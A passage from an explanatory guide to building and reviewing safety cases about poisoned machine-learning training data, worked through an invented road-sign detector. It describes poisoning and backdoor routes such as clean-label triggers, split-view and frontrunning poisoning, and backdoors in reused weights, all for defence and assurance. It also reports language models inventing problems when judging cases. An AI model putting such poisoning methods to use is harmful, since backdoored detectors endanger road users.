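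"The agency verifies the identity of every contributor" works better as an assumption because an auditor can check it and the agency can report a lapse. In general, assumptions about adversarial data should describe arrangements that someone can inspect, and doubts about people's intentions should be written as defeaters.

An exclusion fails if the other document doesn't contain the claim. *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2021) provides several symbols for referring to another argument. The away goal is usually the best choice, because it names one claim. A module reference points to the whole of another argument, so readers would have to work out which claim in the security case, if any, covers the training images. If the security team hasn't written its argument yet, the author can put a mark under the goal to show that another module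 will support it, through a link that the teams have yet to define. GSN also has a mark for goals that other modules may refer to. If the author asks the security team to add this mark, the team learns that the safety case relies on its claim.

An author can decide quite quickly whether to write something as an exclusion, an assumption or a defeater. It is an exclusion if another team has accepted the matter and there is a claim to name. It is an assumption if an owner can give a reason and a warning sign. Anything else is a defeater, including most statements about whether someone has poisoned the data.

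### Three kinds of defeater

The three kinds of defeater come from eliminative argumentation, a method of gaining confidence in a claim by removing reasons to doubt it. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein trace the idea to Francis Bacon. Their example is a claim that a medical device's keypad design does not lead users to enter wrong values. They begin a defeater with "But" if it concerns evidence and with "Unless" otherwise.

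| Kind | What it casts doubt on | Keypad example | Example about poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | Unless one key push registers as two | Unless a former employee swapped 80 images before leaving |
| Undermining | A piece of evidence | But the experts reviewed an old design | But the labeller who planted the wrong labels also wrote the audit report |
| Undercutting | An inference | Unless the team missed some kinds of design error | Unless poisoned images can have correct labels |

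The undercutting example describes the mistake of treating data-quality compliance as evidence against poisoning. A reviewer who asks only whether the label report is trustworthy is looking for undermining defeaters, so they could question the inspectors at length and still miss this mistake.

Goodenough and colleagues also hold that a successful test is evidence only when someone can name the doubt it removes. Safety case authors can apply this to a certificate of conformity by noting beside it which defeater it removes. If they can't find one under the integrity claim, the certificate belongs elsewhere in the argument.

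BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for safety-critical products, used eliminative induction for a certification in 2018. It had previously built its assurance cases with GSN and Bayesian networks. The company found that eliminative induction seemed to make the case "more honest". This is one company's view of its own work, and it does not show that the method finds more faults.

### Defeaters in Assurance 2.0 and challenges in GSN

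In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer can attach a vague doubt, such as "I think something is missing here", to any part of the argument. The doubt makes the affected claim unsupported even before anyone investigates it. Someone then turns the doubt into a specific defeater and builds a small argument beneath it, for or against.

- The defeater is true. The team has to change the argument, and perhaps the system as well. It can then mark the defeater as addressed and keep it as a comment.
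- The defeater is false. The original argument stands, and the defeater can stay in the file for later reviewers who have the same doubt.
- The defeater may be true, but the team accepts the risk and justifies this by likelihood and impact.

A reviewer can also attach a defeater to another defeater, or to the evidence used to answer it. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against a pointless exchange of "it's safe", "no, it isn't" and "yes, it is". Each new defeater should raise a different concern.

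Finding poison can leave a higher-level claim unsupported without making it false. Suppose a test proves that someone planted ten images. Goal 6 is then false, but Goal 1, that the training data do not cause the detector to misread stop signs, is only unsupported, because ten images may have been too few to affect the detector. Concluding that Goal 1 is false would be denying the antecedent, the fallacy of inferring "not B" from "if A then B" and "not A".

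Eliminative argumentation can also form the main argument. The author attaches the exact opposite of a claim, here "someone has poisoned the training data", and then tries to refute every way it could be true. This focuses the discussion on the attacker. However, if even one way is not refuted, the opposite claim could still be true, and the author must also show that the list of ways is complete. For poisoning, showing completeness may be as hard as supporting the integrity claim directly.

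GSN has had a similar feature, called a challenge, since 2021. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) connects it with Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases. A challenge is a dashed arrow from a goal or a piece of evidence to whatever it casts doubt on. If the challenge succeeds, the author draws a cross over the defeated item. An arrow without a cross is an unresolved challenge. An author can answer a challenge by challenging it.

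A GSN challenge can point at an arrow as well as a box. This helps with the mistake of treating data quality as evidence of integrity, because the label report and the integrity claim may both be well written and only the arrow between them wrong. An author can attach a challenge to that arrow saying "Clean-label poison passes this check."

According to Bloomfield and colleagues, GSN relies on expert judgement to decide how far the effect of a challenge spreads. An unresolved challenge low in the diagram therefore doesn't automatically change the status of the top claim the way it would in Assurance 2.0. Authors who use GSN should record the effect on the top claim themselves.

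People disagree about whether a finished case should include defeaters. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby quote a colleague's view that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate", and their software can hide defeaters. Hiding an answered defeater does little harm, but an open one about poisoning has to stay visible because the person approving the car needs to know about it.

### The record for the road-sign detector

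This record continues the invented example of the detector trained on 52,000 photographs from a picture agency. The top claim is that the car is acceptably safe at junctions with stop signs. The record describes the situation shortly before road trials.

#### Assumptions

| Assumption | Owner | Reason | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1. The photographs are the files that the agency delivered, from contributors whose identity it verified | Data lead | The agency's contributor record and a checksum for each file | A checksum differs, or the agency reports a false identity |
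| A2. No labeller can change a label without a second person's approval | Labelling manager | The annotation software enforces this | The monthly log shows a change with only one name |
| A3. The starting weights are the file that the truck's developers released | Machine-learning lead | The checksum matches the developers' own record | The checksum differs, or the developers withdraw the file |
| A4. Every generated image came from one fixed version of the image generator | Simulation lead | The production script loads only that version | A log shows another version, or the supplier issues a security warning |

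None of these assumptions states that the data are clean. A1 could hold even if a contributor with a verified identity poisoned photographs, and A3 could hold even if the truck developers unknowingly released a backdoored network. Both possibilities appear below as defeaters. Two labellers could also get around A2 by working together, although a separate check of all the labels would catch any stop signs they mislabelled.

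#### Exclusion

The record has one exclusion: "This argument covers the images and weights until training ends. Goal S7 in issue 3 of the car's security case claims that nobody can alter the finished model after that." A reader can look up Goal S7 to check whether it covers the time the model spends on the developer's servers before it reaches any car.

#### Defeaters

| Defeater | What would answer it | Status | Effect on the top claim |
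|---|---|---|---|
| D1, against Goal 4 (wrong labels do not cause errors): Unless an attacker labelled stickered stop signs as speed limits | A check of every label | Answered. The team found nine mislabelled stop signs with no sticker or other feature in common, and corrected them | None |
| D2, against the label check: But the check left out images that the team generated later | A check of those images, and checksums that match the training files | Addressed. It was true, so the team checked another 4,000 images and compared the checksums | None now |
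| D3, against the step from Goals 2 to 5 to Goal 1: Unless relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data can still contain a backdoor | A separate claim about tampering | Addressed. It was true, so the author added Goal 6 | None directly, but the top claim now depends on Goal 6 |
| D4, against Goal 6: Unless a contributor planted correctly labelled photographs with a trigger | Evidence that would probably differ if such photographs were present | Open. The security lead must answer it before road trials | Unsupported |
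| D5, against the top claim: Unless the truck network's weights contain a backdoor that survived retraining | Training without those weights | The head of safety accepted it as minor for the first release | None while the acceptance stands |
| D6, against Goal 6: Unless the image generator adds a trigger along with the rain and glare | A test of the generator, or rain and glare from formulas that the team can inspect | Open. The simulation lead must answer it before road trials | Unsupported |

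D1 is a rebutting defeater, D2 is an undermining defeater, and D3 is an undercutting defeater. D2 casts doubt on the evidence that answers D1, so when a reviewer raised D2, D1 reopened, and Goal 4 and the top claim lost their support. The team could close D1 and D2 after checking 4,000 more images, which took under six hours at five seconds per image.

D5 points at the top claim because the truck's images are not part of the detector's training data. Even if Goal 6 is true, the detector could still have inherited a backdoor. Accepting D5 depends on the surveyed map, so D5 reopens if the company cancels the map contract.

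The map does not address D4 or D6. It may keep the car out of the junction, but Goal 6 is about what people did to the images, and the map is not evidence of that. The head of safety had also accepted, at ACP2, that the contributor records can't show anyone's intentions. That decision covers only one weakness in the agency's records, so the security lead still has to provide the evidence for Goal 6.

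#### What the quality evidence answers

The full label check resolves D1 and, together with the checksums, D2. This is a proper use of data-quality evidence against poisoning, because the check would find a stickered stop sign labelled as a speed limit. The original audit of 500 labels would not have been enough.

Counts of rain, fog and glare don't resolve any of the six defeaters, and neither do the balance figures. They are still good evidence for Goals 3 and 5, that gaps and imbalance don't cause errors. The author can also cite them to show that D3 is a real problem, because the data passed every quality requirement and the team still doesn't know whether anyone poisoned them. A certificate of conformity with ISO/IEC 5259-2 doesn't resolve any defeater that the results behind it leave unresolved.

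Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as a count, such as 4|6, meaning that four of six doubts are gone. They count only the most detailed defeaters in each branch, so D2 replaces D1 and the detector has five defeaters. D2 and D3 are gone, which gives 2|5. If the author split D2 into ten defeaters, one for each batch of images, the count would rise to 11|14 without any change to the data, but the same three doubts (D4, D5 and D6) would remain. For this reason, Goodenough and colleagues care mainly about the doubts that remain. It is better to list these than to count them, because a count doesn't distinguish a trivial doubt from a fatal one.

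### Defeater Cards

A table row may not hold enough detail for someone who has to reopen a defeater two years later. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a one-page form based on the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. The table shows a completed card for D4.

| Part of the card | Fields | Entry for D4 |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Identifier, tag, type, version, date, status | D4, clean-label poisoning, adversarial, version 1, 3 December 2026, open |
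| What | Affected claim or evidence, description, source | Goal 6. A contributor may have planted correctly labelled photographs with a trigger. The security lead raised this in a review |
| Why | Rationale, underlying assumptions, severity | The agency takes uploads from the public. An attacker could learn that developers buy its images. The car could enter a junction without stopping |
| Who | Expertise of the people involved, automated tools | A security engineer and a computer-vision engineer, with no automated tools |
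| When | Trigger, frequency, phase | When a car meets a marked sign. Frequency unknown. The attack happens during data collection and the harm in use |
| Where | Component, operating context | The sign detector, mainly at stop signs newer than the map |
| How | Monitoring and mitigation, reliability and validity, limitations, residual risks | The surveyed map limits the harm while its updates are monthly. It does not show whether the images are clean |
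| Comments | Notes | Label, completeness and balance results do not answer this defeater |

The frequency field suits accidents better than attacks. In the paper's card for a drone that must avoid other aircraft, the problem appeared in 15 per cent of 100 test missions. Nobody can obtain such a figure for D4 by driving the car, because an attacker chooses when the trigger appears. The author should write "unknown" rather than "never observed".

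Gohar and colleagues based the form on 16 criteria drawn from 46 papers and their own experience. They tried it on two systems, the drone and a molecular circuit made of DNA, and published 12 more cards covering seven systems. Their own impression was that the cards were readable and exposed hidden assumptions. They leave user studies to future work, so it is not yet known whether the cards help reviewers catch more faults.

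The drone card has every field filled in, and its answer is still incomplete, but the form makes the gap easier to find. The card's defeater is that the aircraft's sensors may disagree when something partly blocks the view or clutters the radar. The proposed remedy keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which deals with only part of this. A reader can see the mismatch because the card's residual-risks field lists the failure of several sensors at once.

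Gohar and colleagues also complain that many published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work." For training data, the equivalent is "Unless the data are poisoned", which doesn't specify anything to test. D4 and D6 each describe a way poisoned data could enter the training set, so the team can assign them to different people and look for different evidence on each.

### Finding defeaters

#### A taxonomy of published defeaters

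Lists of defeaters from past cases are one source of ideas. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters into seven categories: logical fallacies, operating context, validity of evidence, requirements, system structure, adversaries and uncertainty. The researchers searched 20 years of literature, but many papers contained part of an assurance case and no defeaters. The taxonomy is therefore based on six safety arguments from ten papers, including the researchers' own work on drones.

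Security appears in the adversarial category, which has one subtype, malicious intent. The example is someone jamming a drone's communications. The researchers stress that such defeaters can affect safety goals as well as security goals. Training data appears under validity of evidence, where the example is a wind-prediction model whose training data lacked the local winds around tall buildings.

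Poisoning is both a data problem and an attack, and the taxonomy has no example of it. A team using the taxonomy as a checklist might ask about missing data under one heading and jamming under another, and never consider adversarial data. Six arguments are too few to show that poisoning defeaters are rare in practice, and the Adelard templates listed one in 2021. Gohar and colleagues suggest bringing in specialised taxonomies of attacks on machine learning but treat the details as out of scope. A safety case about training data should include one, such as the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues.

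#### Language models

Language models can also propose defeaters. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on two cases that already had human-written defeaters. One case covered the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and had 61 claims and 103 defeaters. The other covered a drone's battery, and had six claims and 20 defeaters. The model received one claim at a time, with no description of the system and no examples.

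In both cases the model fully matched more than half of the human defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 altogether, fewer than 15 per cent in either case. When asked for more ideas about the battery, it produced five that the analysts had overlooked and thought reasonable, including a drone that uses extra power to dodge attacking birds. It also produced redundant and far-fetched defeaters, such as some about budgets. The study measures how much of the human list the model covered, but not how many of its suggestions wasted the analysts' time.

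The misses are more worrying for data quality than the percentage suggests. Many of the defeaters the model missed were doubts about an assumption built into the claim. In the CERN case, for example, the analysts had asked whether a 10-megahertz signal was the right one to monitor, while the model accepted that it was. A similar model might list many ways for a label audit to go wrong but omit the possibility that label accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. The set-up may have contributed, because a model given only a claim can't find a fault in the step from the evidence to the claim. Someone using a model to look for the quality mistake should give it the claim, the document and the supposed connection between them.

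In an early test even further removed from real cases, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*) gave GPT-4 Turbo 22 questions about eliminative argumentation, seven of which required it to write examples. Two researchers marked the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. The model could therefore write a defeater in the proper form, but the questions did not test whether it could find a fault in someone's safety case.

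Both models are several generations old. Current ones would probably do much better, although the newer models in the 2025 study *LLMs as Judges* still invented problems. A team can easily test its own model by removing D3 and D4 from the record, giving the model the rest and checking whether it proposes the two missing defeaters.

### When to stop

A model can write defeaters faster than anyone can answer them, and people can write them nearly as fast. An attacker might make the detector confuse any of its 43 classes of sign with any of the other 42, which gives 1,806 possible defeaters even before counting different triggers. If every doubt makes the top claim unsupported, a determined critic could keep the car off the road indefinitely.

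Researchers accept that the search for doubts has no natural end. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, describes an eliminative argument as identifying all sources of doubt, but the earlier paper with Weinstock and Klein sets a more modest standard. In that paper, the person writing the argument stops when a defeater or claim is so obvious that no further doubt is credible and more argument would add no confidence. They mark the place with a shaded circle on the diagram so that a reviewer can see where they stopped and disagree.

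Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues describe a similar mark, "Assumed OK", which is used to assert that a defeater is false because the answer seems obvious. This is an assumption and, like any other, it should have an owner, a reason and a way to notice if it fails. A set of 52,000 correctly labelled photographs can be unsafe to train on, even though many people would find it obvious that it is safe.

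Bloomfield and colleagues set a stricter test in Assurance 2.0, where the argument must be strong enough that no credible new information would change the verdict. The team has to justify accepting any doubt it cannot remove. If the doubt concerns an attacker, that justification should be based on what would happen to the car, as it is for D5.

Both tests depend on what people consider credible, so someone with security experience should take part in the decision to stop.

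For poisoned data, a sensible rule is to write one defeater for each route into the model, and to split it only when its parts need different answers. D4 then covers all 1,806 pairs of signs if the same test would find any of them. If that test can detect only small stickers, a trigger spread across the whole image needs its own defeater. The main routes into the detector are the agency's contributors, the labellers, the developers' own staff, the reused weights and the image generator, and a team can discuss them all in an afternoon.

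Writing too many defeaters can also be deliberate. Gohar and colleagues use the term "defeater hacking" for omitting or misclassifying defeaters, or choosing easy ones, to make a case look robust. An author could answer 40 questions about blurred images and never write D4. Gohar and colleagues suggest completeness criteria, automatic searches of logs and failure histories, and outside assessors as remedies, but have not tested any of them. Failure histories would help least with poisoning, since a backdoor that nobody has triggered leaves no failures to record.

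## Supplying evidence of integrity and deciding what to accept

The security lead for the road-sign detector still needs evidence for Goal 6, the claim that nobody has deliberately shaped the training data, at source or later, to change the detector's behaviour. No single document can support all of that. A checksum can't reveal what a photographer did before uploading a file, for example, and detecting changes an employee made last week takes more than a list of photographers. Splitting the claim by the route an attacker would take makes the work manageable.

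*Development-time threats*, by the security non-profit OWASP, lists where someone can change data: at the supplier, in transit to the developer, in the developer's storage or, for a model obtained from outside, in the data its supplier used. Insiders can carry out several of these attacks. For the detector, Goal 6 divides into goals on the source of the photographs, the labelling, the generated images, and storage and transfer. The truck network's weights need a separate goal alongside Goal 6.

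### Quality and tampering in official guidance

Most government advice on what evidence to collect separates accidental defects from tampering. The clearest example is supply-chain guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), released with seven agencies from other countries. It has separate questions for developers about how they ensure that data are high quality and unbiased, and how they ensure that nobody has maliciously tampered with them. It also matches each risk to attacks in NIST's taxonomy, with five entries for poisoning and none for low-quality data, which is marked "not an intentional attack".

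*Machine learning principles*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes the same distinction for labels. Data may be labelled poorly but in good faith, or an adversary may have mislabelled examples or inserted triggers.

*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with American, Australian, British and New Zealand partners, distinguishes malicious changes from unintentional errors less clearly. Its chapter on malicious data also covers duplicates and statistical bias, and one of its remedies for poisoning is "data quality control". That remedy includes detecting poisoned samples through integrity checks, statistical deviation or pattern recognition, so a label-accuracy report alone would not satisfy it, though an author might quote the phrase to defend a certificate.

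The British government commissioned Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* to accompany its voluntary code. The guide covers errors, biases and malicious entries with a single control, data cleaning and validation. A developer could clean the data only for errors and still report that the control is in place, so a reviewer should ask which checks were meant to detect tampering.

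OWASP says standard data-quality checks are of some help but "not sufficient", and finds that the ISO/IEC 5259 series offers no approach to detecting malicious changes.

### Evidence for each route

#### Source

Supplier checks usually come first. OWASP suggests reviewing a supplier's reputation, security practices, access controls and claims about where its data came from. For the picture agency, the useful questions are how it verifies identities, whether anyone inspects uploads, and whether it would tell customers about a dishonest contributor. The NSA also recommends requiring a formal certificate that the data are free from known compromised material. An agency that has never looked for poison can truthfully sign such a certificate, because it covers only known problems.

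Provenance records can help reviewers find suspicious images. If one account uploaded 200 images of speed-limit signs with stickers in a month, someone should inspect them. But an attacker can split the uploads among 20 accounts, and OWASP warns that false or incomplete provenance claims limit how useful these records are.

Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and developers download the pictures later. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys an expired domain on the list and replaces its pictures. According to the NSA, enough control to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. If the curator recorded a hash, or cryptographic checksum, of each picture when making the list, the replacements will not match and the developer can discard them.

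In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot. The snapshot then includes the edits, so checking its hash will not reveal them. The NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way.

The agency's photographs have the same problem as the snapshot. D4 is the doubt about whether a contributor planted correctly labelled photographs with a trigger before uploading them, and only a test that examines the photographs or the trained model can address it. The security lead could hide known poison in a copy of the dataset, then run a purpose-built filter to see what it finds. If it finds eight of ten kinds of planted trigger, the reviewer has a rough detection rate for those ten kinds, but an attacker may have used a kind that wasn't tested.

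The NCSC cautions that most testing of such techniques has taken place in academia, and advises using untrusted data only as a last resort. Developers may therefore have the strongest evidence about their data's source if they switch to a different one, such as photographs from their own cars.

The size of the dataset is poor evidence against poisoning. The NSA and OWASP both suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poison if there are few poisoned examples, but Souly, Clarke and their colleagues showed that extra clean data may not weaken a poison and can even strengthen it.

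#### Labelling

The NCSC advises vetting labellers in proportion to the harm that mislabelling could do. If vetting isn't feasible, it suggests dividing the dataset so that no labeller can access all of it.

Dividing the data may not be enough to prevent poisoning. If the detector's 52,000 images were split into ten equal segments, each labeller would have 5,200. Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data was enough in the traffic-sign attack described earlier. Here, that would be 260 images, or 5 per cent of one segment. A labeller who can't alter the pictures would have to use something already in them as a trigger, such as graffiti, so the attack would be harder but still possible.

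Having more than one person label each item gives better evidence. NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), the earlier edition of its guidance, suggests giving each item to several labellers and raising an alert when they disagree. The second labeller should not see the first label and should preferably work for a different firm. Two labellers who collude can still defeat the check, and it does not catch poisoned items that are correctly labelled.

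#### Reused weights

The truck's developers can publish a hash of their weights, as Sotiropoulos recommends for models that developers share. A match confirms that the detector's team has the file that the truck's developers released. This check would expose a substituted model. The NCSC describes such a case, in which researchers uploaded an altered language model to a public hub, disguised as a popular one. The hash would still match if the released file already contained a backdoor.

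The British code allows a developer to use a model with an unknown history if the developer justifies the choice in writing, assesses the risk and adds controls. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a vendor chooses an undocumented fraud-detection model because it raises fewer false alarms. The vendor scans the model file, tests the model with adversarial inputs and introduces it gradually, starting with low-risk cases. Fewer false alarms are a good commercial reason to choose the model but aren't evidence that it is clean. The gradual introduction is more useful in a safety case, because it limits the harm if the model has a backdoor.

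Developers can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. OWASP describes pruning, which deletes parts the network doesn't need, and further training on clean data. One method needs clean examples equal to only about 0.1 per cent of the original training data. Using the agency's photographs would be circular, since nobody knows whether they are clean, but the team could photograph a small set of signs itself. Removal may fail, and it changes the model, so the team would have to repeat its safety tests. The team could avoid the problem by training without the truck's weights.

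#### Synthetic data

D6 is the doubt that the image generator adds a trigger along with the rain and glare. A hash of the generator and a log of its runs show which version made each image, but not whether that version adds a trigger.

The team has both the photograph that went into the generator and the image that came out. It can subtract one from the other and look for a mark that recurs across many images, since realistic rain should vary. This would probably find a yellow square, but it might miss a trigger that resembles a particular pattern of raindrops. A trigger would be much harder to hide if the weather effects came from formulas that engineers can read.

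Official advice on synthetic data differs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre prefers real data because generation can introduce bias, which is mainly a quality concern. The NCSC, concerned mainly with tampering, suggests considering synthetic or limited data instead of data from an untrusted source. However, a generator from an unknown supplier would also be an untrusted source.

#### Storage and transfer

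This route has the best evidence. Changing a single pixel gives an image a different hash, and nobody can practically make a different file with the same hash. The developers record the hashes when the files arrive, compute them again just before training, and compare the two sets. A deliberate forger can get around the simple checksums that catch transmission errors, so the safety case should name the method used.

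A digital signature also identifies whoever approved the file. The NSA recommends signing the original data, having people sign their own revisions, and keeping the history in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. Permanent edits such as cropping become new entries. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developers should stop the run and audit the data.

Access logs help detect tampering by people who have permission to change the data. Sotiropoulos suggests alerts when someone updates data outside the normal process, and OWASP suggests looking for changes made outside office hours. Neither check would catch a dishonest employee who uses the approved software during office hours.

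The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that hashes do not cover changes made before publication. A matching hash therefore shows that the data are unchanged since someone computed the hash, not that they were clean at that point. The check also fails if an employee can replace both an image and its recorded hash. The NCSC points out that non-malicious processes can corrupt files in storage or transit, so a mismatch does not prove an attack.

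### How far a matching hash lowers suspicion

Suppose a reviewer initially puts the probability of poisoning at 5 per cent, with 2 per cent for the source, 2 per cent for labelling and 1 per cent for storage. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that an attacker used at most one route. The developers hashed the files once labelling was complete, and comparing the hashes later detects 99 per cent of any tampering after that point.

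In a hypothetical set of 10,000 such projects, 9,500 have clean data. Someone poisoned the data at the source in 200, during labelling in another 200, and in storage in the remaining 100. The hash check exposes 99 of the 100 projects poisoned in storage. Of the 9,901 projects whose hashes match, 401, or about 4 per cent, have poisoned data.

The table adds two more pieces of evidence. Clean data pass every check, while a second labelling detects 90 per cent of tampering by labellers and a backdoor test detects 80 per cent of poison from the source.

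| Evidence so far | Poisoned at source | Poisoned in labelling | Poisoned in storage | Projects left | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 5.0% |
| Matching hashes | 200 | 200 | 1 | 9,901 | 4.1% |
| Also a second labelling | 200 | 20 | 1 | 9,721 | 2.3% |
| Also a test for backdoors | 40 | 20 | 1 | 9,561 | 0.6% |

A matching hash is strong evidence against tampering in storage, with a likelihood ratio of 100, but weak evidence against poisoning by any route, with a ratio of about 1.25. Even a perfect hash check would leave the suspicion of poisoning at about 4 per cent. The developers would gain far more by spending their next week of work on labels or sources.

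The figures also hold only if attackers don't react. If every insider who would have altered the stored files knows about the hashes and acts before the developers compute them, all 500 poisoned projects pass and the suspicion stays at 5 per cent.

### Accept, accept with conditions or return the case

Accepting the case means the reviewer agrees that the evidence supports the claims as worded, for the stated use. Accepting it with conditions means the case is good enough only within limits, such as a short trial, and each condition has an owner and a date. The reviewer returns the case when the decision depends on evidence nobody has supplied, or when nobody has authority over the remaining risk. Returning it does not imply that the data are poisoned.

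Four criteria help to decide.

- Severity of the hazard. A detector whose error could kill someone needs evidence for every route. If an error only wastes goods, the reviewer can leave most routes to ordinary precautions.
- Access. An attacker needs a way to influence the data and, for a backdoor, a way to present the trigger later. Anyone can upload a picture to a public agency, and anyone can put a sticker on a road sign.
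- Other channels. The NCSC warns that poisoning can be extremely difficult to detect, but adds that "no model exists in isolation", so developers can design the whole system with security in mind. A second channel counts only if the same attack would not defeat it as well.
- Ownership. The owner of the remaining risk needs the authority to withdraw the system and the budget to fix it. The British code accepts that some risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a developer applies, so every system needs such an owner.

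Not every second channel helps against a backdoor. In the Adelard templates, Bloomfield and colleagues divide a safety monitor into guards for the environment, the component's health and the component's behaviour. On a clear day with a working camera, the environmental and health guards may not flag a problem when a stop sign has a sticker on it. A behaviour guard could flag one if it had independent data on where the stop signs are, which the surveyed map provides.

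The next table applies the criteria to the road-sign detector and to a hypothetical tomato sorter. The sorter uses a camera to classify tomatoes by ripeness and opens one of two flaps above a conveyor belt. The company took all 6,000 training photographs in its own greenhouse, and two employees labelled them. The developers trained the model from scratch on a computer with no outside connection.

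| Criterion | Road-sign detector | Tomato sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A car enters a junction without stopping | A tomato falls into the wrong crate |
| Access | Public uploads, and signs that anyone can reach | Two labellers and the developers, in a closed building |
| Other channels | A map with monthly updates, which omits new signs | A separate circuit stops the belt when someone opens the guard |
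| Owner | The head of safety for the truck's weights, but nobody for D4 or D6 | The production manager |

#### The tomato sorter

The reviewer can accept this case. Even if an employee poisoned the data, the classifier could only open the wrong flap, and the circuit that protects people doesn't depend on the classifier, so the safety argument doesn't need an integrity claim. Hashes and an access log are still worth keeping because they cost little, but a test for backdoors would waste money.

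#### The road-sign detector

The reviewer should return this case. The hazard is fatal, strangers can reach both the data and the signs, D4 and D6 are still open, and road trials are about to begin. The hashes and the full label check are sound, but they cover other attack routes.

A revised case could justify a limited trial, on these conditions:

1. The simulation lead replaces the generated rain and glare with effects from formulas, and the team retrains the detector. This answers D6.
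2. The security lead reports what the backdoor filter found, which planted triggers it missed, and whether the contributor records contain anything odd.
3. The trial uses only roads whose map is less than a week old, with a trained driver who is ready to brake at every stop sign.
4. The head of safety accepts what remains of D4 in writing, for the trial only.
5. Before the car goes on sale, the developers retrain on photographs from their own cars and without the truck's weights, or submit new evidence.

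The author also has to reword the case. It should leave Goal 6 visibly unsupported and base the claim about the trial on how the map and the driver limit the harm. The reviewer also has to check that the map company does not use the same truck network to find signs, because if it does, one backdoor could defeat both channels.

### Events that reopen the decision

The NSA considers verification necessary each time new data or user feedback enters the model. Other events matter even if the data stay the same.

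| Event | What to examine again |
|---|---|
| The team retrains on new images or labels | Every route, for the new files |
| The picture agency, labelling firm or image generator changes | The supplier checks and the assumptions about that supplier |
| A hash does not match, or a log contains an unapproved change | Storage, and every model trained since the last match |
| Someone reports poison at the agency or in the truck network | Whether the sources and dates overlap with the team's own records |
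| Researchers publish an attack that the backdoor filter misses | D4 and the estimated detection rate |
| The car will use new roads, or map updates become less frequent | The other channels |
| The company names its picture agency in public | Access, because attackers now know where to upload |

Watching for changes in performance is not enough, because a backdoor may cause none until someone displays the trigger. Until then, it may escape the NSA's rule of thumb that gradual changes suggest drift (a natural shift in the inputs) and abrupt ones suggest an attack.

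If the team finds poison, it will need to restore an earlier version of the data and model. Sotiropoulos recommends keeping backups of a known good state for this purpose. A backup made before the discovery may still contain the poison, so the team has to know when each batch of images arrived.

### Dividing the work between safety and security

Much of this work belongs to the security team, and someone trained in hazard analysis has no special skill in reading access logs or judging a backdoor filter. But the security team needs the safety assessor's help to tell which changes to the data are dangerous. A team that mainly protects company networks may give low priority to a sticker that fools a sign classifier, because it leaks no customer records and takes no server offline. The NCSC lists supply-chain risk as a concern for machine-learning staff, senior decision-makers and security professionals.

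The safety assessor should describe the hazard and the misreading that leads to it, and supply the exact wording of the claim that needs support. For the detector, the misreading is a stop sign read as a speed limit, and the claim is Goal 6, including the words "at source or later". The security assessor works out who could cause the misreading and how, judges the tests, and records which attacks would and would not show up in the evidence.

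The safety assessor then compares that answer with the claim. Suppose the security team reports that its image store is well protected. This may be true and may satisfy every rule the team works under, but it covers only storage. The safety assessor is the person most likely to notice that the claim also includes the agency's contributors. Neither assessor should accept the remaining risk on the company's behalf, because that decision belongs to the owner.

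### Keeping the demand in proportion

Developers may also object that nobody can prove the absence of poison, so a reviewer who asks for proof will block every system. Official guidance partly supports them. The NCSC wants developers to apply its principles in proportion to the risk, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre accepts that training several models and comparing them may be impractical for lower-risk uses. Sotiropoulos suggests a simple checklist for the suppliers of small organisations.

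The criteria already allow for this, as the tomato sorter shows, and some of the evidence takes little time to produce. An ordinary computer can hash 52,000 photographs in less than an hour, and writing "nobody has tested these images for backdoors" takes a minute. Retaking the photographs could take months, so a reviewer should demand that only when the hazard is serious and nothing else limits it. A tight budget is a legitimate reason to collect less evidence, but it doesn't make a label-accuracy report more relevant to tampering.

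The objection is strongest for models trained on text or images from across the web, where no developer can check every contributor. The NSA describes filtering at that scale as best-effort. It also advises organisations that lack the resources for due diligence not to use web-crawled datasets until better trust infrastructure exists, which many developers will find unrealistic. A developer who uses such data anyway will probably never be able to support the full integrity claim. The safety case then has to rely on the rest of the system to limit what the model can do. If the model's errors could kill people and nothing would prevent this, the reviewer should return the safety case.
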